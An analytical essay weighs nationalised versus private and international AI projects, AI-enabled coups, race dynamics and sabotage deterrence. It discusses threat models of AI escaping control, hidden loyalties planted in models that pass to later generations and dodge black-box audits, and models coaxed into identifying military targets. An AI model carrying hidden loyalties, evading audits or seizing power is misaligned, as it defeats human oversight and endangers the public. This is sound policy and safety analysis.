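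The comparison of Gini coefficients is less convincing about control. Bostrom's illustrative share classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1 percent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the lowest class, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree. A national project, however unfair to foreigners, would give poor Americans the same vote as rich ones.

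Shareholders who protect a company from seizure may also protect it from safety rules. A senator with a fortune in AI shares has reason to oppose both nationalisation and a six-month pause. Common Dreams argues that public shareholders and fixed spending commitments make a pause less likely even when a company's own safety researchers recommend one. Bostrom answers that boards can legally consider more than immediate profit, especially in a public benefit corporation, whose charter gives it a wider mission. The government could also order the pause, but safety would then depend on officials being willing to overrule a large and influential group of investors.

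Some of his protections would make the weights harder to secure, because each foreign data centre that stores them is another place they could be stolen from. American policy has also moved away from his model. The government barred every foreign national from using Fable 5, so it would probably not let China buy a fifth of the company that made it. But Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 brought his model closer to reality.

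Bostrom accepts that regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. The company might then need government representatives on its premises, a permanent oversight board, or a public-private partnership, which he says could amount to soft nationalisation. So he is defending private ownership and investors' rights more than AI companies' independence from the state.

### An international project

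Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international project would give other countries influence over a few important decisions and leave the rest to the United States. It is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project.

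The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for all countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that bought shares would have none. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the other founders could block a release that the United States wanted but couldn't approve one without its support.

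An international project would restrain an American president better than a national one would. Each founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centres, and the project would split the encrypted model weights among those countries. But it would involve more bureaucracy, more openings for spies, and a long negotiation. The permanent agreements for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, took from 1969 to 1973 to negotiate and bring into force, though it was already operating under interim ones. Bostrom thinks international staff would make secrets harder to keep, and notes that the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building a rival system.

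Forethought tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option. But the author has grown more hesitant, according to a footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal. The author now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for any monopoly, national or international, because a monopoly's main benefit is time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

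### What the answer depends on

Whether a single project would be safer depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If commercial pressure is enough to produce obedient models, there is little to gain from putting one organisation in charge. If alignment needs months of work, and no company can spare that time while others are catching up, a monopoly could be worth serious political risks.

Whether a merged American project would have time for extra safety work depends on its lead over rivals. With a two-year lead, it could spend a year on safety. With a three-month lead, it would be in nearly the same position as a private lab with a close competitor. The lead would be much shorter if China could steal the model weights, and even a long lead would help only if the government were willing to use it up.

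Centralisation loses most of its security advantage if the state can protect several labs. The argument for merging them is much stronger if officials have only enough skilled people and secure sites to protect one project.

Finally, the safety of a government-led project depends partly on whether courts and a legislature can restrain the government. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. American courts can still rule against a president, as one did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But that court's final ruling came six months after officials had acted, which may be too slow to matter if AI advances within weeks.

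### The verdict under two sets of assumptions

The case for a single government-led project is stronger if the United States is two years ahead, alignment is hard, and the government can properly secure only one site. It also helps if the president obeys the courts and Congress can inspect the project and cut off its money. The case for several companies is stronger if the lead is three months, companies have solved most of alignment because customers insist on reliable models, and the government can secure several labs. It is stronger still if the president ignores court orders and Congress doesn't resist.

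The percentages below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. They compare several supervised companies with one national project. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that the three disasters are equally bad and that at most one of them happens.

| Disaster | Long lead, lawful state: several labs | Long lead, lawful state: one project | Short lead, lawless state: several labs | Short lead, lawless state: one project |
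|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Stolen weights cause a catastrophe | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| A small group seizes power permanently | 3% | 6% | 4% | 12% |
| Total | 29% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

With a long lead and a lawful state, the single project is safer even though it doubles the risk of a seizure of power. It has time to fix a dangerous model, and officials have good reason to think it will stay under the law. With a short lead and a lawless state, the project has no extra time and few problems left to fix, and a president who ignores the courts gets the most powerful technology in the country. The risk of losing control of the AI even rises slightly, because China speeds up in response to the merger.

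In the first case, several labs would be safer only if the chance of a seizure of power under the single project were above 16 percent, rather than 6. In the second case, the single project would be safer only if that chance were below 4 percent, rather than 12. People who think extinction is much worse than dictatorship would give the first row more weight, which would favor the single project in the first case but not in the second.

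The assumption that the government will act lawfully is the hardest to rely on, because it has to hold for later presidents as well as the one who orders the merger. Congress could set up a national project under a president it trusted, but the next president would inherit it. By then the separate labs might have lost their staff, chips and investors, and would be very hard to rebuild.

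## Could a few people use AI to seize control of a state?

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove a government. In a self-coup, a leader who took office legally uses illegal means to stay in office. Both normally require many people to cooperate. Much of the case against merging the labs is based on the fear that AI will make those people unnecessary.

### The people a plotter needs

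In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Together they commanded most of the country's armed forces, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces keep a government responsive to its people. They can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow the government, or let someone else overthrow it, if it badly harms the part of the population that soldiers come from. This second check can work even if no soldier ever disobeys, because the ruler only has to fear that they might.

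Armies rely on obedience but leave some room for judgement. Torges (2026) notes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that soldiers may question an order that doesn't fit the situation, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". The whole force therefore doesn't automatically carry out an illegal order from the top.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders often fails to prevent repression or coups. Soldiers have fired on protesters many times, and by one count about half of the 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. Military coups also start with disobedience, by officers who have stopped serving the lawful government. An army of machines that always obeyed the elected president would make a coup by generals less likely, but it would be far more dangerous under a president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election.

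### How AI could replace them

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a particular leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so they obey some illegal orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because military systems would get a lot of scrutiny. But a commander-in-chief has a legitimate claim to obedience, and in a constitutional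 crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult for someone to give a prominent model such a loyalty without colleagues noticing, because it would take a lot of technical effort. This protection weakens once AI systems do the research and few people supervise them. A company leader could then have one generation of models pass the loyalty to the next. A military that tested its new weapons carefully might still be too late if the AI that designed them was already disloyal.

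Finally, a few people might have much stronger AI than everyone else. Labs already use models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. In that case, a four-month head start would be comparable to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Whoever had exclusive use of such a model could get better advice than any opponent on propaganda, political deals and loopholes in the constitution. That advice could help with a self-coup even if the army were still entirely human.

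The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos makes the danger of someone taking over an automated army by hacking it feel much nearer. Mythos is good evidence that AI can find software flaws at scale. But no such army exists yet, and although access to Mythos was restricted, no single group had exclusive access.

### Presidents, officers and company leaders

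A head of government has the least need for secrecy. A president can openly ask for systems that follow presidential orders, cite national security as the reason, and demand early access to the best models. Military officers command weapons directly but usually have less influence over how a lab trains its models. They would benefit most from a badly designed chain of command that let a few people direct many machines without going through human subordinates.

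Company leaders have the technical knowledge but no authority to command soldiers, so they would probably depend on hidden loyalties or on capabilities that the government didn't know about. They might also gain power without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of companies' internal use of advanced AI, warns that governments could come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations. Foreign enemies might also seize control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a successful cyberattack on an automated military could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas most attacks only destroy them.

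State control of AI reduces the risk that company leaders will seize power, because officials can inspect their work, restrict what they build and stop them from using powerful models in secret. But it may increase the risk that officials will seize power, because they get better access to the models and more say over whose orders the models follow. Under private control, a president who wants a more obedient model has to ask a company that might refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but the company's leaders face less supervision.

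The severity of the trade-off depends on the degree of state involvement. If inspectors can examine a lab's training data but can't use its models, they make it harder for the lab's chief executive to carry out a plot while giving the president very little extra power. A power to block releases is more dangerous, since officials could use it to favour a loyal company. The risk from officials probably rises most when the government gets exclusive use of the strongest models or takes over the lab. The best arrangement for preventing coups is therefore likely to let inspectors see a lot but limit who in government can use what they see.

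Dario Amodei used the argument about refusal during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), he told an interviewer that constitutional protections depend on the idea that "there are humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons might not provide this protection. He is right about the weapons, but as the head of a frontier lab, he is also one of the people to watch in this kind of analysis.

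### Who would have to adopt the safeguards?

| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it | Related steps by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Labs, in training; armed forces, in their specifications | Labs trained public models to refuse some harmful requests; the Pentagon sought models without company limits on lawful uses |
| Several independent overseers | Labs, the executive and the legislature | Signers of the White House Accord promised to hire external auditors |
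| Audits for hidden loyalties | Labs, which would have to open their models and training data | Researchers tested audit methods on models built for the purpose |
| Military procurement rules | Defence ministries, or legislatures through spending laws | The Pentagon bought from more than one lab, but excluded Anthropic |
| Access for courts and legislatures | Labs by agreement, or legislatures by law | Judges reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after it had acted |

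The steps in the last column are much weaker than the safeguards they relate to. For example, external auditors might check only whether a company follows its own safety policy, and a judge reviewing a contract dispute isn't given access to the model.

Torges offers a reason why protection against foreign hackers is likely to come before protection against a president. He compares automated forces with nuclear weapons, which also give a handful of people overwhelming power. Nuclear states use codes to authenticate orders, limit the damage from any one compromised part of the system, and sometimes require more than one person to approve a launch. Commanders have good reason to want authentication and containment, which keep hackers and faulty machines from taking over their forces. They have much less reason to want a second person who can overrule them, and such a rule usually needs their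 agreement.

### Would the safeguards work?

Teaching AI to refuse illegal orders is hard. Forethought wants military AI to sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. A plotter with a powerful AI adviser might find a loophole that human soldiers would dismiss but that an AI trained to follow the letter of the law would accept. If the AI instead deferred completely to a court, the judges could stage the coup themselves. People can ignore a supreme court that declares itself the government, but an AI built to obey the court might keep doing so.

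Forethought more tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers alone would then be responsible for putting down an armed revolt. Testers could check this rule more easily than a general duty to obey the law, though they would still need to look for unusual cases, such as a system that couldn't tell a citizen from an invader.

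Current refusals are easy to get around. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that the company Vals AI tested commercial models and found that about half identified military targets as soon as someone asked, and nearly all did so when told it was for a game. Nobody had designed these models to recognise an unlawful command. But a plotter could also give a military model a false account of events, and the model might have no independent way to check it.

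The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause doesn't help much. A supplier could accept it and still train its models to refuse illegal orders, but a model that judges legality for itself will sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake. The appeals court in Anthropic's case treated possible refusals as a legitimate security concern, which gives suppliers a reason to make their models refuse less often.

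Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that the department would never carry out unconstitutional mass surveillance, because it would be illegal. Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026) answers that illegality doesn't stop a government from doing something. The safeguard is meant for cases in which an official's assurance turns out to be false.

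Auditors need access to more than the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a planted loyalty, while checks on its training data were much more reliable. A chief executive with something to hide would withhold that data, so auditors would need a legal right to it. Forethought also recommends examining the training code and the record of changes to it, and protecting all this material from senior executives as well as outsiders.

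Buying from several suppliers would keep one disloyal company from controlling the whole force. But the benefit disappears if all the suppliers use the same lab's AI to design their weapons. In February 2026 only two AI providers, one of them Anthropic, had the Pentagon's approval for classified use, according to Reason. Forcing out a supplier that refuses a contract term makes it harder to keep several independent suppliers.

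Forethought proposes dividing command as well, so that no one person can direct enough autonomous weapons for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group, which would force a general to go through people who can refuse. Or orders to a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Either arrangement would slow an army down, so a government at war might abandon it. A remote off-switch would be quicker to use, but a plotter who controlled it could disable the forces trying to stop the coup.

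Courts and legislatures would also need their own AI. If only the president's staff had a superhuman adviser, members of Congress might not understand a plan in time to oppose it. Forethought recommends giving trusted people, including legislators from more than one party, the same access to strategic AI as the head of state. It also recommends keeping records of how officials use any capability too dangerous to share.

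A determined leader could remove many of these protections first. Forethought accepts this but thinks a protection is harder to remove once it is well established and doesn't make the AI less useful. A president who had to abolish a known rule would also warn everyone else, though the warning would be of little use if they no longer had any power to act.

### How much of the military would have to be automated?

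Coups have succeeded with very small forces. Forethought cites 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 who removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It infers that automating part of a military could be enough for a coup.

This is only partly convincing, because these small groups won while most other soldiers stood aside. In Gabon, French troops restored the president within days. Ten robots would have no special advantage over ten soldiers if the rest of the army was willing to fight them. The number of people who control a decisive share of the force matters more, and Torges argues that this number normally falls with every person removed from the chain of command. The danger therefore grows well before all the soldiers have been replaced.

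Today's armed forces do not seem automated enough for a few people to seize control of a state. Torges cites the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in which one crewed plane directs a handful of drones that replace human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad objective and coordinates a swarm by itself. Such drones leave people fewer chances to refuse orders, but people still fuel and arm them and decide where to send them.

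Automation has gone further in the choice of targets. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day with AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said people would always make the final decision to fire. Even if people have only seconds to approve a strike, targeting software can't guard a parliament or arrest ministers. A coup that relied on machines alone would need robots that could do these things among civilians for weeks, and no army is known to have many such robots.

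### What coup research adds

In *Seizing Power* (2014), which Forethought cites, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters often seize broadcasting stations to make their success look inevitable. Coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

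If Singh is right, AI could help a plotter before it replaced many soldiers. A convincing false report that most of the army had changed sides might be more useful than a small robot army. But officers who know that AI can produce false reports may wait for better evidence, and delay usually favours the government.

The theory also helps explain why controlling a few buildings isn't enough to control a country. A new ruler needs power stations, banks and tax offices to keep working, and their staff can strike. Forethought replies that AI could do this work too. That would require automating much of the economy, which is far harder than automating part of an army. But soldiers with AI surveillance might intimidate workers long before AI could do those workers' jobs.

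Rulers have traditionally protected themselves with several armed forces that can check one another. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that this makes coup attempts more likely to fail, which supports the case for divided command and several AI suppliers. But creating a new rival force can provoke the existing one. The same might happen if a president set up an automated guard outside the normal chain of command.

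### Objections from AI safety researchers

People who worry mainly about misalignment may doubt that a human plotter would stay in charge. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. If an AI took over a country and then obediently handed it to a person, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

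The participant's argument suggests that a coup by a person could end as a takeover by AI. Coups are therefore no less worrying, and measures against either threat would also help against the other. Multiple approvals and off-switches, for instance, restrict a rogue AI as well as a disloyal general. Some people conclude instead that a small group should hold power because only it could stop dangerous AI from spreading. Stopping the spread does require someone with the power to enforce rules, but they can remain subject to courts and elections.

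Another objection is that focusing on plots is too narrow. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes governments that automate their police, intelligence services and armies for ordinary reasons, then use better surveillance to predict protests and stop them before they can exert pressure. Nobody would need to plan a coup or build an AI with a hidden loyalty. Citizens might keep their elections but lose the influence they had because the government needed their cooperation. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would not prevent this if the legislature had approved every step.

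## How does state control affect rivalry between states?

When a government takes control of its country's AI labs, it changes what foreign governments think those labs are for. A private lab loses customers if it falls behind a foreign competitor, while a state may fear for its independence and take bigger risks to catch up. But governments can also sign treaties and enforce them at home, so state control could make a race either more dangerous or easier to stop.

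### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team can get there sooner by skimping on precautions. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
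- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, cutting precautions rarely changes who wins.

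In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, so all the teams choose the same safety level and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. This costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

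*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least *en*, everyone takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

With two teams and µ at 0.4, an enmity of 0.25 leads each team to choose a safety level of 0.4/(0.25 × 2) = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If enmity is 1 and the teams' technology and skill are unchanged, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

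The formulas for better-informed teams give the rest of this table, again for two teams and a µ of 0.4.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, low enmity (0.25) | Chance of disaster, high enmity (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 79% | 87% |
| Every team's capability | 49% | 87% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win by being careful, so it loses little by cutting precautions, and stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a capability lead of Δ can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. Above that level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

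Extra teams usually increase the danger too. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the risk at low enmity rises from 20 to 68 percent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

### When the teams are states

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but merging labs into national projects can increase the risk if it also raises enmity, which matters as much as the number of teams. Suppose that five American and Chinese companies compete with an enmity of 0.25, which gives the 68 percent risk above. If each government then merges its own country's labs, leaving two projects that regard each other as mortal enemies, the risk rises to 80 percent. In this version of the model, going from five teams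 to two makes the race safer only if enmity stays below two and a half times its starting level.

The example shows that counting competitors isn't enough. A merger between an American and a Chinese lab might reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them, whereas a merger of American labs to defeat China would probably increase the enmity. The example can't show that nationalisation would make things worse, because nobody has measured enmity between AI developers.

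Enmity between states could exceed 1, meaning that a government would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it should be taken seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, they report that when physicist Arthur Compton's colleagues worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million.

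States also spy on each other, so they probably know more about their rivals than companies do about theirs. In the model, this knowledge makes the outcome worse. In reality it could also help, because two governments can't trust an agreement to slow down unless each can check what the other is doing. Espionage without an agreement could be the worst combination, since each side would learn how close its rival was without any promise of restraint.

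The model leaves out much of what makes states different from companies. Its teams can't sabotage each other, start a war, form alliances or inspect each other's work. They choose a safety level once and can't change it after a small accident. In the model, precautions only cause delay, although some safety research makes AI more useful. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, and most strategies proposed for the United States depend on whether this is true.

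### A lead for the democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI first and, in words that Katzke and Futerman quote, "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He hoped that the result might be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The case for such a strategy needs four premises:

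1. Whoever first has powerful enough AI will be able to dominate everyone else.
2. Domination by an authoritarian state would be much worse than domination by democracies.
3. Authoritarian states will try to build it whatever the democracies do.
4. The democracies can win the race and stay in control of what they build.

The strategy requires a good deal of state involvement, since only governments can deny chips to rivals or equip their armies with AI, but it doesn't require governments to own the labs. Amodei has since moved somewhat away from a simple race by calling for the state to block unsafe training runs.

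The physicist Max Tegmark disputed the fourth premise in a reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race would have no winner. He would rather have countries develop AI tools with limited abilities and not build AGI until someone can show it is safe. His objection is decisive for anyone who shares his estimate of the risk, but it won't persuade a government whose experts say control is nearly solved.

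A coalition that openly seeks permanent military superiority gives its rivals more reason to fear its success. This can outweigh the extra time for caution that supporters of a democratic lead often say it would provide. In the formula Δ/*e*, the safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by enmity. If the coalition doubles its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity rises from 0.25 to 1, that level falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A long lead helps most when the country behind doesn't think that losing would destroy it.

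### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two beliefs that motivate the race to build superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a government with these beliefs should not want to race. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

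If an American superintelligence could make Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons useless, both countries would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. America could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race them. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal the construction and electricity use. America's rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for precautions.

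Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because the project helps China keep up if China can steal the research, and an attack becomes more tempting if it can't.

Another reason is that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, or other states would have time to catch up or interfere. But developers would find it hardest to keep control of AI when it is improving that quickly. The third reason is that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who command it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

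Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

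The outcome depends heavily on those numbers. If a government thought that racing alone was worth 12, it would race whatever its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off even though each has acted sensibly. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, found that the race to AGI could take this form.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that they will lose control of a superintelligence they are about to build. They also think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider equally bad, so they go ahead. If inspections reduced the 20 percent to 5, the same officials would stop. A government will therefore accept the trap argument only if it thinks building superintelligence is more dangerous than being cheated.

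There is some evidence that belief in a decisive advantage pushes people towards haste. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage recommended more aggressive measures, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures. Evidently, not everyone who holds this belief draws the same conclusion from it as Katzke and Futerman.

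Other opponents of racing, such as Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning at much less risk. To answer both arguments, advocates of racing would have to show that the winner's advantage would be big enough to justify the danger, but not so big that rivals would go to war to prevent it.

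The weakest part of Katzke and Futerman's case is verification. They think inspectors could control superintelligence more easily than AI in general because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian work and would not yet be part of the economy. This describes a secret compound much better than it describes companies that train their best models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers, and that sell each model before using it to help build the next. Katzke and Futerman also concede that inspection would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

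### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments will hold back voluntarily, because militaries want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project, which they expect China to attack or sabotage. Instead, they propose making the threat of sabotage explicit, an approach they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

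Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, and that AI projects are fairly easy to damage. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI must therefore expect others to disable its project, and if it knows this, it may not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists by default but that governments need to make it more stable.

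They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spying on a lab's staff, devices and internal messages.
2. Secretly spoiling a training run or making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking data centres or their power plants with malware.
4. Bombing data centres or power plants.
5. Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To keep the standoff from escalating, governments would make clear what they would do at each step, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify that ordinary AI services were not part of a bid for dominance. AI systems might do some of the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, so that no foreign official saw its secrets. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres so heavily that sabotage became impossible. Building the largest ones underground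 would take three to five times as long as normal construction anyway.

This last condition creates a problem for state control. A common reason for a government to take over a lab is that it can protect the lab better than a company can, but under MAIM, very strong protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues still want labs to guard their model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. A government would therefore need security good enough to stop these actors while leaving its data centres vulnerable to a superpower, and it would have to persuade its own generals that this was sensible.

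### What can a rival see?

A state can use satellites to see a data centre and estimate its power use, but it needs spies or inspectors to learn whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that security at most labs is remarkably lax, which makes spying easier. Spying might become harder if governments took over the labs' security.

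In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr also fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They propose inspections and regular contact to reduce the problem.

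This reply is partly right, since intelligence agencies will watch foreign labs whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. But a government that has announced what would make it attack is under pressure to do so even if a report is ambiguous, because doing nothing would weaken its threat. Inspections would help, but they would probably have to start before any such threat, because a state would not welcome inspectors from a rival that is preparing to sabotage its data centre.

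### Where is the line?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also considers a clearly communicated red line essential to deterrence, and its *Refining MAIM* finds that the MAIM proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without people. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the US power grid.

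The comparison with the power grid is of limited help. A national blackout is obvious and does not result from gradual improvements to a commercial product, whereas AI research is becoming automated gradually, as METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests. A foreign government that wanted to stop autonomous research would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow, and the lab itself might not know when humans had stopped making important contributions.

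One critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. They also suggest that inspections would let governments agree on limits that apply earlier in development, which would leave more room for error. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check than a limit on autonomy, although it would also cover harmless models.

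### Would sabotage lead to war?

Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, threats to stop a whole national effort by bombing data centres aren't credible. MAIM would then depend mainly on hacking and insiders. These can delay a project, but a lab that keeps backup copies of its model can restart a spoiled training run.

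He also thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so both sides would have a reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of prevention, so people shouldn't judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They consider sabotage a proportionate act of self-defence against a bid for total dominance, which they see as the real aggression. They expect international norms to change accordingly once governments understand the stakes.

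The Iranian comparison is not very reassuring. Iran was at war with the United States in 2026 even though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China has them. A government whose data centre has been attacked will also judge for itself whether the attack was proportionate. It may accept an unexplained fault in a training run, just as states have tolerated a lot of espionage, but the upper half of the escalation ladder looks much more dangerous.

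Critics at RAND also argue that sabotage may be too weak to deter. A state that suffers sabotage loses no more than it would by giving up its project, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, force the state to spend money on defences, and show whether it was determined to continue despite repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a delaying tactic, but it gives less support to the claim that the threat alone would keep states from trying.

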